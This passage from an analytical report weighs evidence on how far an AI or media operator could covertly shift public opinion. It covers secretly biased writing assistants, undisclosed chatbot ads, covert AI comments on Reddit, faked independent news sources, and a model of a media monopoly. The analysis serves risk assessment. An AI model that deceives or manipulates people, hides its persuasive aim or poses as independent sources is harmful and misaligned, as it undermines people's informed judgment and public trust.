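Party loyalty seems to have a stronger effect. In the fourth study, Stanford students voted with their own party on 2.38 of 3 obscure proposals, where guessing would give 1.5. They rated their party's influence on their votes lower than other students who read their answers did. But every student saw the same party backing each proposal, so some may have liked their party's proposals for other reasons. Pronin and colleagues also cite work by Cohen (2003), who varied which party seemed to support a policy. The party's position strongly shaped people's views of the policy. They denied that it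 affected them but recognised that it would affect the average Democrat or Republican.

Pronin and colleagues explain the pattern by an "introspection illusion". We judge whether other people have conformed by looking at what they did, but we judge ourselves by searching our thoughts for a wish to conform. We usually don't find one, because much social influence works without such a thought. In the party study, students who had written down more thoughts about their party rated themselves as more influenced by it. The students who judged them had read the same thoughts but gave them almost no weight. Pronin adds in a later review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, that people may also overestimate how biased others are, so the gap probably comes both from underestimating our own bias and from overestimating other people's.

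### Reasons that turn out to be wrong

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that when people look inside themselves for the causes of their opinions, their answers are often no better than an outsider's guess. In one demonstration, shoppers picked what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

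In another experiment, people judged an applicant after reading details such as her looks and academic record. Their accounts of how each detail had affected their judgement were highly inaccurate and matched the guesses of people who had not read the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with common theories about why people make such choices. When those theories are correct, people's accounts will be correct too. The stockings were also an extreme case, because they were identical and shoppers had no real reason to prefer one pair, so position could determine their choice.

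In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) found a similar mistake outside the laboratory. They asked 810 Californians why they tried to save energy. Respondents rated protecting the environment as the most important reason and other people doing it as the least. But how often they tried to save energy correlated at 0.45 with how often they thought their neighbours did, and at 0.06 with the belief that saving energy helps the environment. The survey alone proves little, since people who save energy may just assume that their neighbours do too.

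The researchers then hung printed notices on the doors of randomly chosen households in a Californian town. Some notices said that most people in the community were saving energy. Others urged people to save energy for the sake of the environment, society or their budget, or gave only energy-saving tips. Over the next month, households that read about their neighbours used 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day and the others used 14.17, or about 9 per cent more. Yet people who read the notice about neighbours rated it the least motivating of the five. A month later, its advantage was no longer statistically significant.

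This is close to a small-scale version of the scenario, because a printed message about what most people do changed its readers' behaviour and they didn't credit it. But the message requested something hardly anybody opposes, and the effect faded quickly. Nolan and colleagues also suspect that the effect would have been smaller if people had noticed it, since people often try to correct for a bias they notice.

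Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that people can lose track of their own political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked 162 people during the 2010 Swedish election campaign to mark their views on issues that divided the left from the right. The researchers used sleight of hand to swap some of the answers for ones that put the person in the opposite camp, then asked the person to explain them. People noticed at most 22 per cent of the altered answers, and many argued fluently for views they had not expressed. Afterwards, up to 48 per cent seemed open to voting for the other side, counting those who were or became undecided.

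In a follow-up, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that some of the change remained a week later, and that explaining the false answer aloud made the change larger. The trick requires a forged record of someone's own answers and a face-to-face conversation about it. It works because people mistake the opinion for one they already held, not because they are given arguments for it. A broadcaster can't do this to a listener, though it could tell a whole audience that people like them had always held an opinion.

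### Asch's experiments

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s are the usual evidence that people give way to a group. A student sat with about seven other people, who were all working for Asch, and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did this alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. In 12 of the 18 rounds, everyone else gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn.

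When the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, Asch's 123 students followed it 37 per cent of the time and answered correctly the other 63 per cent. About a quarter of the students never gave way, and only a few did so nearly every time. Asch was as interested in independence as in conformity, but textbooks have tended to report only the conformity.

Students in Asch's experiment made about a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answer, and about a third as many when they could write their answers down privately. Much of the conformity was therefore students publicly agreeing with answers they didn't believe. When Asch interviewed the students afterwards, those who had conformed underestimated how often they had done so, as Pronin's students did half a century later.

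The result held up when Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland. The error rate was 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. When the group gave opinions on political statements instead, 38 per cent of answers conformed.

An operator could only partly use this kind of pressure. A radio listener at home is more like the students who wrote their answers down, because nobody is watching. The effect of a single dissenter also supports the historical evidence that one independent network can undo much of a near-monopoly's influence. A station could still shape what people are willing to say in public, which matters if others then mistake their silence or agreement for belief.

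### Influence from AI that users did not notice

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side. People who used it wrote more in favour of that side and leaned towards it in a survey afterwards, and most were unaware of the influence.

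Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people, on contested issues including the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people didn't notice that it was biased or that it had influenced them. The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared during writing than when people read similar suggestions as static text, so a newspaper could not reproduce the whole effect. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence.

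Advertising may be equally hard to notice. In The Media Online, the computer scientists Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin describe giving 179 people everyday tasks to do with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one included undisclosed advertisements in its advice, and one labelled its advertisements. A user who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. Tang and Shin report that the advertisements influenced which products people chose. They also report that half of those who received "sponsored and disclosed ads", which may mean both the unlabelled and the labelled versions, did not notice any advertising language.

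Many users preferred the chatbot with advertisements and called it friendlier and more helpful, although it did 3 to 4 per cent worse on many tasks. But many acknowledged that the AI had affected their decisions, and some said they had handed the decision over to it completely. They did not notice, however, that a seller had paid for the chatbot's advice.

A public might be deceived about a message's influence or about its source. Someone can know that a leaflet is propaganda but not notice its effect on them, or know that a presenter changed their mind but not who wrote the script. Disclosing the source helps only with the second problem, and perhaps not much, since labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive in the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues.

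### The case that people are hard to fool

However, there is an evolutionary argument that people should not be easy for untrusted parties to manipulate. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) developed a version of it in *Epistemic Vigilance*. Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides. If listeners were routinely deceived, those who ignored other people would do better than those who listened, and listening would die out. Since people listen to each other constantly, they must filter out enough falsehoods to make listening worthwhile.

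Sperber and colleagues argue that people filter what they are told by judging both the source, for competence and goodwill, and the content, for how well it fits what they already believe. People can do this without being aware of it, much as walkers on a busy street seem to pay no attention to each other but step aside at once when someone is about to bump into them. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

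If vigilance is mostly unconscious, people may be as bad at reporting their resistance as they are at reporting their conformity. Someone can distrust a presenter without being able to explain why. This weakens the argument from poor self-knowledge to gullibility, which assumes that people must consciously detect an influence to resist it.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, applied the idea to mass persuasion in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda, advertising and demagogues mostly fail to change minds, and seem to succeed when they tell people what they already think or give them an excuse for what they already want to do. In his view, people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. He also thinks that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. Most people who said they believed that a Washington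 pizzeria was hiding abused children did nothing about it, though they would surely have acted if they had seen such a crime themselves.

The small effects of political advertising and the backfiring of Nazi broadcasts in some German cities fit Mercier's account. The AI conversations that moved opinion by 10 points or more fit it less obviously, but they are compatible with vigilance, because people who listen to reasons should change their views when they hear more of them. His account has more trouble explaining why false claims were about as persuasive as true ones when the AI argued for conspiracy theories, at least among undecided people.

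The evolutionary argument also has limits. It concerns untrusted parties, so it has little bearing on a newspaper that has been reliable for twenty years. It also predicts that people's defences are strongest where a mistake harms the person who makes it. Someone who believes a bad mechanic loses money, but a voter who is wrong about a trade treaty loses almost nothing, since one vote rarely changes the outcome. People therefore have less reason to guard their political beliefs, which might be the ones an operator most wants to change. But beliefs held with so little at stake may be of little use to an operator who needs people to take risks.

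### Repetition and false independence

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even if only once and with no other evidence for it. A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated this effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Knowing the correct answer does not reliably prevent it. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements such as "a sari is the skirt worn by Scotsmen" among people who could name the kilt when asked. A familiar sentence is easier to read, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of truth.

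A station can broadcast the same claim every evening, but Hassan and Barber (2021) found that the second exposure does the most to make a claim seem true and each later one adds less. Henderson and colleagues (2021) found that the effect was still present but much smaller after a month. Most of the experiments use trivia, in which few people have any stake. Riesthuis and Woods (2023) found no effect for statements of social and political opinion, and repetition also does little for wildly implausible claims. Repetition can therefore make an unfamiliar claim seem plausible, but there is little evidence that it reverses a conviction.

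Repetition also distorts people's sense of what others think. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found that readers' estimates of how widely a group held an opinion rose almost as much when one member stated it three times as when three members each stated it once. Repeated broadcasts from a single source could therefore make an opinion seem more widely held than it is.

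Control of all the media is a more serious problem for vigilance, because people check a claim partly by seeing whether other sources agree. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true and thinks a newspaper is twice as likely to print it if it is true as if it is false. If one newspaper prints it, the chance rises to 18 per cent. If five independent newspapers print it, the odds double five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and the chance rises to 78 per cent. If one operator secretly writes all five, the chance should stay at 18 per cent, but a reader who believes the newspapers are independent will reach 78 per cent without making any error in reasoning.

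People may treat reports as independent evidence even when they can see that the reports share a source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people several news articles that supported the same conclusion. Readers were about as confident in the conclusion when all the articles relied on a single original source as when each relied on a different one.

An AI would find it hard to pass off its reports as the work of independent sources in a country with open borders, foreign broadcasts and journalists who compare notes. The deception would also fail on subjects that people can check for themselves, such as the price of bread. But most people have only reports to go on when the subject is a distant war or a new disease, and neither intelligence nor self-knowledge would help them detect that the reports had one author.

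### Failing to notice and being easy to influence

The experiments support the first half of the claim reasonably well. People underestimate some influences on themselves, particularly their peers and party, and they misremember their earlier opinions. The other half doesn't follow, partly because small influences are the hardest to notice. If someone's answers vary by several points from one day to the next, they couldn't detect by introspection a shift as small as the one an average presidential advertisement causes. People who change parties are more likely to know it, because they and their friends can usually remember how they voted.

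People can still be easier to persuade when they don't realise they are susceptible, as Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) showed in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*. They taught people to recognise advertisements that used bogus authorities, such as an actor dressed as an expert. The lesson worked best when the researchers first proved to participants that such an advertisement had just fooled them. People who had assumed that only others fell for it learned less. Yet the warnings about biased writing assistants made no difference, possibly because viewers can look for a bogus expert once they know the trick, whereas people warned about slant still don't know which facts are missing.

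Unnoticed conformity can also work against a broadcaster. Cohen's participants followed their party without realising it, which would help a broadcaster who spoke through the party and hinder one who spoke against it. The same listener may be very easy for one broadcaster to influence and almost impossible for another, yet feel equally independent of both.

People's unawareness most clearly gives an operator time, because nobody complains about an influence they haven't noticed. The third-person effect may shorten that time. Douglas and Sutton cite research in which people who saw a larger gap between the media's effect on others and on themselves were more willing to support censorship. The public could therefore demand that an AI's television station be closed to protect other people, even if hardly anyone thought it had affected them personally. A government that ran the station could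 use the same fear to close its rivals. The officers on Iwo Jima acted on a similar fear when they gave way to leaflets that had apparently persuaded none of their men.

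## From effects on individuals to a whole population

Experiments measure how far a message moves people who have read or heard it. A population also includes people who never receive the message, ignore it, forget it or hear a convincing reply, so the average change across a country is smaller. A simple model multiplies the effect by the share that survives each of these losses:

population shift = share reached × share attending × effect on those who attend × share of the effect that lasts × share not cancelled by rival messages

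Suppose a campaign reaches 60 per cent of a country and half of those people pay attention. The message moves them by 4 points, a third of the effect is left a month later, and rival messages cancel half of what remains:

0.6 × 0.5 × 4 points × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.2 points

No single term is very small, yet the population moves only a twentieth as far as the people in the experiment.

Two of the five values are based on measurements. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the AI arguments that Argyle and colleagues tested moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The psychologist David Rand, quoted in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), said that about half the effect of AI conversations remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Both figures may be too high for a broadcast because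 they come from people who had agreed to take part in a study. The shares for reach, attention and rival messages are assumptions, and they vary greatly between campaigns.

In Rand's experiments, about one in 25 Americans changed their voting intention where the shift was almost 4 points, and about one in ten Canadians and Poles did where it was 10 points. Each point therefore corresponded to roughly 1 per cent of voters. At that rate, a shift of 0.2 points would change the voting intention of one voter in 500, or 100,000 people in a country with 50 million voters. That could decide a very close election, and the effect could grow if it pushed a group past a threshold, but it would not change what most people in the country believe.

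The model treats the five terms as independent, which they rarely are. If most people who listen to a party's broadcasts already support it, there are fewer minds to change than the model assumes, and if undecided people listen most, there are more. The model also leaves out listeners who repeat the message to their friends.

### An operator who controls all the media

For an operator who owns every press and station and can repeat a message for years, most of the terms would be larger.

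| Term | One campaign | Monopoly for years | Evidence for the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 0.6 | 0.9 | Plausible where nearly everyone has a radio or television |
| Share attending | 0.5 | 0.7 | A guess |
| Effect on those who attend | 4 points | 7 points | Experiments with AI-written messages in Britain |
| Share that lasts | 1/3 | 1 | Weak |
| Share not cancelled | 0.5 | 1 | Follows from a complete monopoly |
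| Population shift | 0.2 points | 4.4 points | |

The total is 22 times as large. Better writing multiplies the total by only 1.75, while repetition and the absence of rivals together multiply it by 6, so most of the operator's power would come from owning the media, with or without an AI.

The 7-point effect has the best support, though it could be too low. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports that AI-written messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points in an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues on 1,601 Americans. But the messages covered topics including geoengineering and importing medicines, on which few people have firm views. Attention is much harder to estimate. People with only one station may listen more, or they may learn to ignore it and switch off when the news begins.

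Whether the effect lasts depends on what repetition adds. Suppose a station broadcasts a message once a month, each repeat has as much effect as the first broadcast, and a third of the accumulated change survives to the next month. Just after a broadcast, the total approaches 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 times the effect of a single broadcast. Just before the next one, it falls to 0.5 times that effect. The table's value of 1 is midway between the two.

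If weekly broadcasts each had the full effect of the first, their combined effect would level off at about 29 points, more than four times the effect of one broadcast. That is implausibly high, because repeated exposure seems to add less each time. But if later broadcasts added nothing, opinion would drift back even while they continued. The true figure lies between these extremes, and experiments with single messages can't narrow it down.

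Most regimes also can't silence every rival, since people can still talk to each other and may receive foreign stations. Even so, 4.4 points is similar to the estimates for real broadcasters, which range from about 3 points for Nazi radio in March 1933 to nearly 9 for NTV in Russia. Those estimates are for votes, however, and NTV had no monopoly.

Testing matters more once an operator has this much reach. If testing adds 2 points to a message's effect, it adds 0.1 points to the population shift in the ordinary campaign and about 1.3 points under the monopoly.

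### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion begin with a participant who has agreed to discuss politics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when an AI has to wait for an opening. This preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
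- Another used the same kind of chatbot without any such instruction.
- The last group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, these effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points. On a two-option question about the policy, the changes were 1 and 21 percentage points.

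With about a thousand people in each group, chance alone would typically move such a comparison by about 0.04 standard deviations, unless the analysis adjusted for people's earlier opinions. The covert effect could therefore be zero or twice the estimate. Either way, it is far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

The open conversation moved people about as much as AI conversations have in survey experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The covert chatbot probably had too few chances to persuade them, because people ask chatbots for recipes, computer code and help with letters, and may discuss economic policy only a few times in eight weeks, or never. Its small average effect is consistent with about one user in eleven receiving the equivalent of a full open conversation and the rest receiving nothing.

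Another possible explanation is that an AI argues more weakly when it has to hide its purpose, because a long list of facts against the user's view would look suspicious. Some of the effect may also have faded, since a remark in the first week had seven more weeks to wear off, whereas the open conversation came at the end. An operator would need to know which explanation is right, because more frequent exposure would help only if lack of exposure was the problem.

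Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a persuasive conversation. That is a reasonable conclusion about chatbots in a country with a free press, but the experiment differs from a media monopoly. A chatbot's user chooses the subject, while a station's owner can open every news bulletin with the same economic policy. The participants could still read newspapers and hear politicians who disagreed with the chatbot. They were also persuaded privately, so they couldn't see a growing number of other people agreeing. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years some regimes have controlled the radio.

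The result is more discouraging for an operator who wants to stay hidden. A newspaper could slip an occasional slanted sentence into articles about sport or gardening, perhaps without anyone noticing, but its readers would get as little exposure as the chatbot's users. To get a larger effect, the newspaper would have to argue more openly and more often, which would make its purpose easier to see.

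### Attention as the bottleneck

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the social effects of AI, made a similar argument before the experiment appeared. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. A more persuasive AI removes neither difficulty, so it raises one term in the population model and leaves the others unchanged.

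Studies that pay participants can't measure how scarce attention is. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change "under enforced exposure". Such research therefore doesn't address whether people consider it legitimate for an AI to approach them about politics.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, some American campaigns used AI agents to text voters and converse with anyone who replied. One consulting firm, Vector Political, sent more than 3 million messages, which led to just over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is about 1.2 conversations for every 100 messages, though the share of people who replied would be higher if the firm texted some of them several times.

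At that rate, even a conversation that moved opinion by 10 points would move the people who received a text by only 0.12 points on average. A leaflet that moved its readers by 7 points would need fewer than 2 per cent of recipients to read it to match that average. The AI's advantage in conversation helps little if its operator has to start those conversations with strangers, so a press or station might do better even with less persuasive messages.

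Attention is easier to get where people have already offered it. Researchers posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The members didn't know that an AI had written the comments. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade*, reports that these comments changed more minds than people's comments did. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, which analyses the comments, the researchers stopped the experiment after an ethical backlash. The experiment suggests that covert AI persuasion can work outside a survey, but few places attract people who want their views challenged.

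People also pay attention when they ask a question themselves. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports estimates that 8 to 40 per cent of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask. It also describes an audit in which 160 ChatGPT users put election questions to their own accounts just before the midterms. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The analysis is preliminary, and such a slant would reinforce opinions more than change them. A company or an AI that controlled the answers could slant them the other way, and it would be influencing people who had chosen to ask.

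Campaigns already try to influence those answers from outside. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention*, the technology chief of an organisation that recruits candidates describes a system that tracks what chatbots say about its candidates. One candidate in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognise that the office he was running for was real. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia, where chatbots could find them. An operator with a newspaper could do something similar on a larger scale by publishing articles for chatbots to find and repeat to people who had never bought the paper.

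The opposite view, that a powerful AI would not have to compete for attention, assumes that the AI already controls most of the channels. If it influenced nearly everything a person sees, as in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the shares for reach and attention would both be close to 1. Simon's bottleneck applies to an operator still trying to gain control of the channels.

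### The missing evidence outside experiments

If AI were as persuasive in public life as it is in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for them after the midterms and found no sign of a comparable effect on elections or social media, while accepting that AI out-argues expert humans in studies (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

His first example is political advertising. Spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. More than 90 per cent of it supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that if the ads had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

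Some attempts to use AI for mass persuasion have engaged few people. In one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 per cent of those targeted replied, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

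His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. The participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and trust the AI as a source, while the AI has room for long, orderly arguments. Outside experiments, a canvasser may have only a moment to speak before the resident closes the door.

The election results are weaker evidence than the failed text messages. At 100 dollars per persuaded voter, a common estimate for ordinary campaigning, 187 million dollars would win over about 1.9 million people. In an electorate of around 100 million, that effect would be indistinguishable from a four-point polling error. If the ads had changed minds weeks earlier, the polls would already have reflected the change, and there would be no late swing to find. The results do count against the idea that AI makes campaigning irresistible, because an overwhelming effect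 should still have been visible.

The ads were also a poor test of AI's ability to argue. Campaigns used AI mostly to produce images, many of them deliberately absurd, rather than the fact-filled arguments that worked in experiments. One image showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies dressed in bronze armour inside a Trojan horse. A programmer in Dallas, quoted in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't remember any details. A Republican strategist expects AI ads to be indistinguishable from others by 2028, but they would still need a good argument.

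The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may not have come to light, and that people who have been targeted have a reason to keep quiet. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication, said that most small operations fail to reach an audience but can have more effect if influencers or politicians share their content. He worries less about changed votes than about a slow loss of trust in institutions, which can't be measured from election results. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can improve the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that it is uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion.

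Some foreign operations have tried to exploit readers' trust in existing publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes two that it shut down, one Russian and one Iranian, which used invented journalists and a think tank as cover. The Iranian operation published about 100 articles under false names from July 2025, most of them about relations between Iran and the United States. An article in an existing publication reaches readers that a new social media account would not have, and an operator who owned the publication could reach them without a false identity.

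Tadepalli limits his argument to AIs that communicate directly with people, and sets aside AIs that control a platform and manipulate its recommendations. His evidence therefore suggests that a good persuader achieves little without an audience, but leaves open how much one could achieve with a national broadcaster.

### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign's cost per persuaded voter depends on both how persuasive its messages are and how much attention they get. Chen and colleagues estimated this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, including the cost of getting voters to see the message. Simon reports that the estimate was $48 to $75 with language models and $100 with traditional methods.

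On these figures, a million dollars would persuade 10,000 people by traditional methods and between 13,000 and 21,000 with AI. This is a useful saving for a campaign, but it doesn't give it a new kind of power. AI makes the persuading itself almost free, so most of the remaining cost must come from reaching people. Chen and colleagues also found that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily than AI persuasion. A campaign can pay to show an advertisement to another million people, but it has no obvious way to get another million to talk to its chatbot.

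A broadcaster that already has an audience pays little or nothing extra to reach it, so its cost per persuaded person could be far lower than either estimate. AI would save it the cost of writing and much of the cost of testing, but these are small parts of a national campaign's budget. Operators with their own media therefore have the greatest effects, even though AI saves them less than it saves operators without media.

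Cheaper persuasion could also change what rulers use it for. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an elite needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. Because it may want a different policy later, a single elite gains by keeping the public evenly divided. Reversing a 51 per cent majority requires converting just over 1 per cent of the public, while reversing a 90 per cent majority requires converting more than 40 per cent. In the model, cheaper persuasion brings about an even division sooner.

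The result can reverse when two opposing elites alternate in power, because whichever one governs has a reason to build a majority so large that the other can't afford to overturn it. Cheaper persuasion can therefore make the public either more divided or more united, depending on how secure the rulers are.

The model has no data on real elites, and it assumes that they can buy changes of opinion at a known price, which the failures of 2026 make doubtful. Its most useful point for the broadcasting scenario is that an operator may not want everyone to believe the same thing. An operator with a monopoly and uncertain plans might prefer a closely divided public, because it could then change the majority view in either direction by shifting opinion a few points.

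### Rival messages and corrections

Rivals may cancel more or less than the assumed half of the effect, depending on how many people hear their reply and how strong it is. If a message moves people 4 points and half of them also hear an equally strong reply, the average shift falls to 2 points. If all of them hear a reply worth 3 points, it falls to 1.

Chong and Druckman (2007) tested such contests in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They gave people different combinations of arguments for and against a policy, some strong and some weak according to earlier tests. When people heard strong arguments from both sides, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had heard neither. A strong argument usually beat a weak one, even if people heard the weak one more often. Sometimes a weak argument heard beside a strong one pushed people away from the position it supported.

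Repetition alone would therefore be a poor strategy against a competent rival. An AI that wrote stronger arguments would gain more, though its opponents could use AI too. Chong and Druckman found in later experiments that when people heard the two sides weeks apart, the more recent message often influenced them more, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Either side can send the most recent message in a free press, but only the operator can do so under a monopoly.

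A rival can also correct a false claim instead of making a new argument. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade anyone. It fell by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, not detectably less than with the standard version. Replies about half as long kept most of the effect. Only the version that avoided evidence and reasoned argument did much worse.

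Short corrections would suit a newspaper or radio bulletin, but they have to be ready in time. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could counter these theories within days, while investigators still knew little, and it admitted when there was too little evidence for a conclusion. But a false report on the eve of a vote may leave no time for a correction.

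A correction, like the original message, also has to hold people's attention to have an effect. Suppose a false report holds the attention of 30 per cent of a country, and a correction that completely undoes its effect on anyone who hears it holds the attention of a separate random sample of 30 per cent. Only 30 per cent of the people who were misled will hear the correction, so 70 per cent of the damage remains. More of it remains if the people who heard the report avoid the station that corrects it.

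Separate ownership makes replies and corrections possible in the first place. Suppose an independent owner in the monopoly example takes a fifth of the operator's reach, and its replies cancel half the effect among the rest. The population shift falls from 4.4 points to:

0.72 × 0.7 × 7 points × 1 × 0.5 = 1.8 points

Losing the audience alone would have lowered it only to 3.5, so the replies matter more. But the independent owner has to be widely heard and really independent.

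### Whether exposing the source helps

People may discount a message when they learn who is behind it, but the evidence for this varies with what they learn. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, even though more than 90 per cent of the readers who saw a label believed it, as Qazinform reports. An AI can argue from good evidence, so knowing that one wrote a text is no particular reason to distrust it.

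Revealing the purpose seems to have a larger effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot presented as campaign outreach. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The chatbot behaved identically in every group, but some participants saw a card disclosing its persuasive aim, and others saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

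A general warning can also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a warning before a conversation in which an AI tried to change their views gave participants some protection. One of the studies also tested a warning that described the motives of the particular AI they were about to talk to.

These results seem to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where announcing the aim made no detectable difference, possibly because the AI was using evidence to argue against conspiracy theories. People can accept a fact from someone whose motives they know. But a political campaign chooses facts that suit its cause, so listeners who know its aim have more reason to wonder what it has left out. If that is right, exposing the aim would harm operators who rely on selective or false claims more than those who have the evidence on their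 side.

Exposure can also cost a hidden operator its access to the media, though under a monopoly nobody is left to publish the discovery.

### Laws and developers' policies

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if several conditions hold:

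1. The system has the aim or the effect of materially distorting how a person or group behaves.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban doesn't require proof of intent, so it could cover an AI that learned through testing to deceive people, even if nobody planned it. But honest persuasion remains legal, however well an AI has tested it. And if a campaign moved millions of people by a fraction of a point, it would be hard to prove that anyone took a different decision or suffered significant harm. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security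 purposes, and a government might claim this exemption as cover for propaganda.

The Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, took effect in August 2026. They require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and publishers to label AI-written text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. Such text is exempt from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper owner with an obedient editor could therefore print AI-written propaganda without a label. The required disclosures also cover only whether an AI is involved, and the British experiment suggests that people are better protected by knowing what the AI is trying to make them believe.

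The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires news companies to disclose who owns them and member states to assess how media mergers would affect the diversity of news. About 30 US states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, according to KPBS, but not all of those laws require a disclaimer. CBS News notes that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

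OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models, originally listed persuasion as a risk to measure and grade. At the highest grade, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories. It said it would address the risk by other means, such as rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

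Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra precautions. The new level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It refers to changes that happen during interactions with the model, so it fits a chatbot better than leaflets that a model wrote and somebody else printed.

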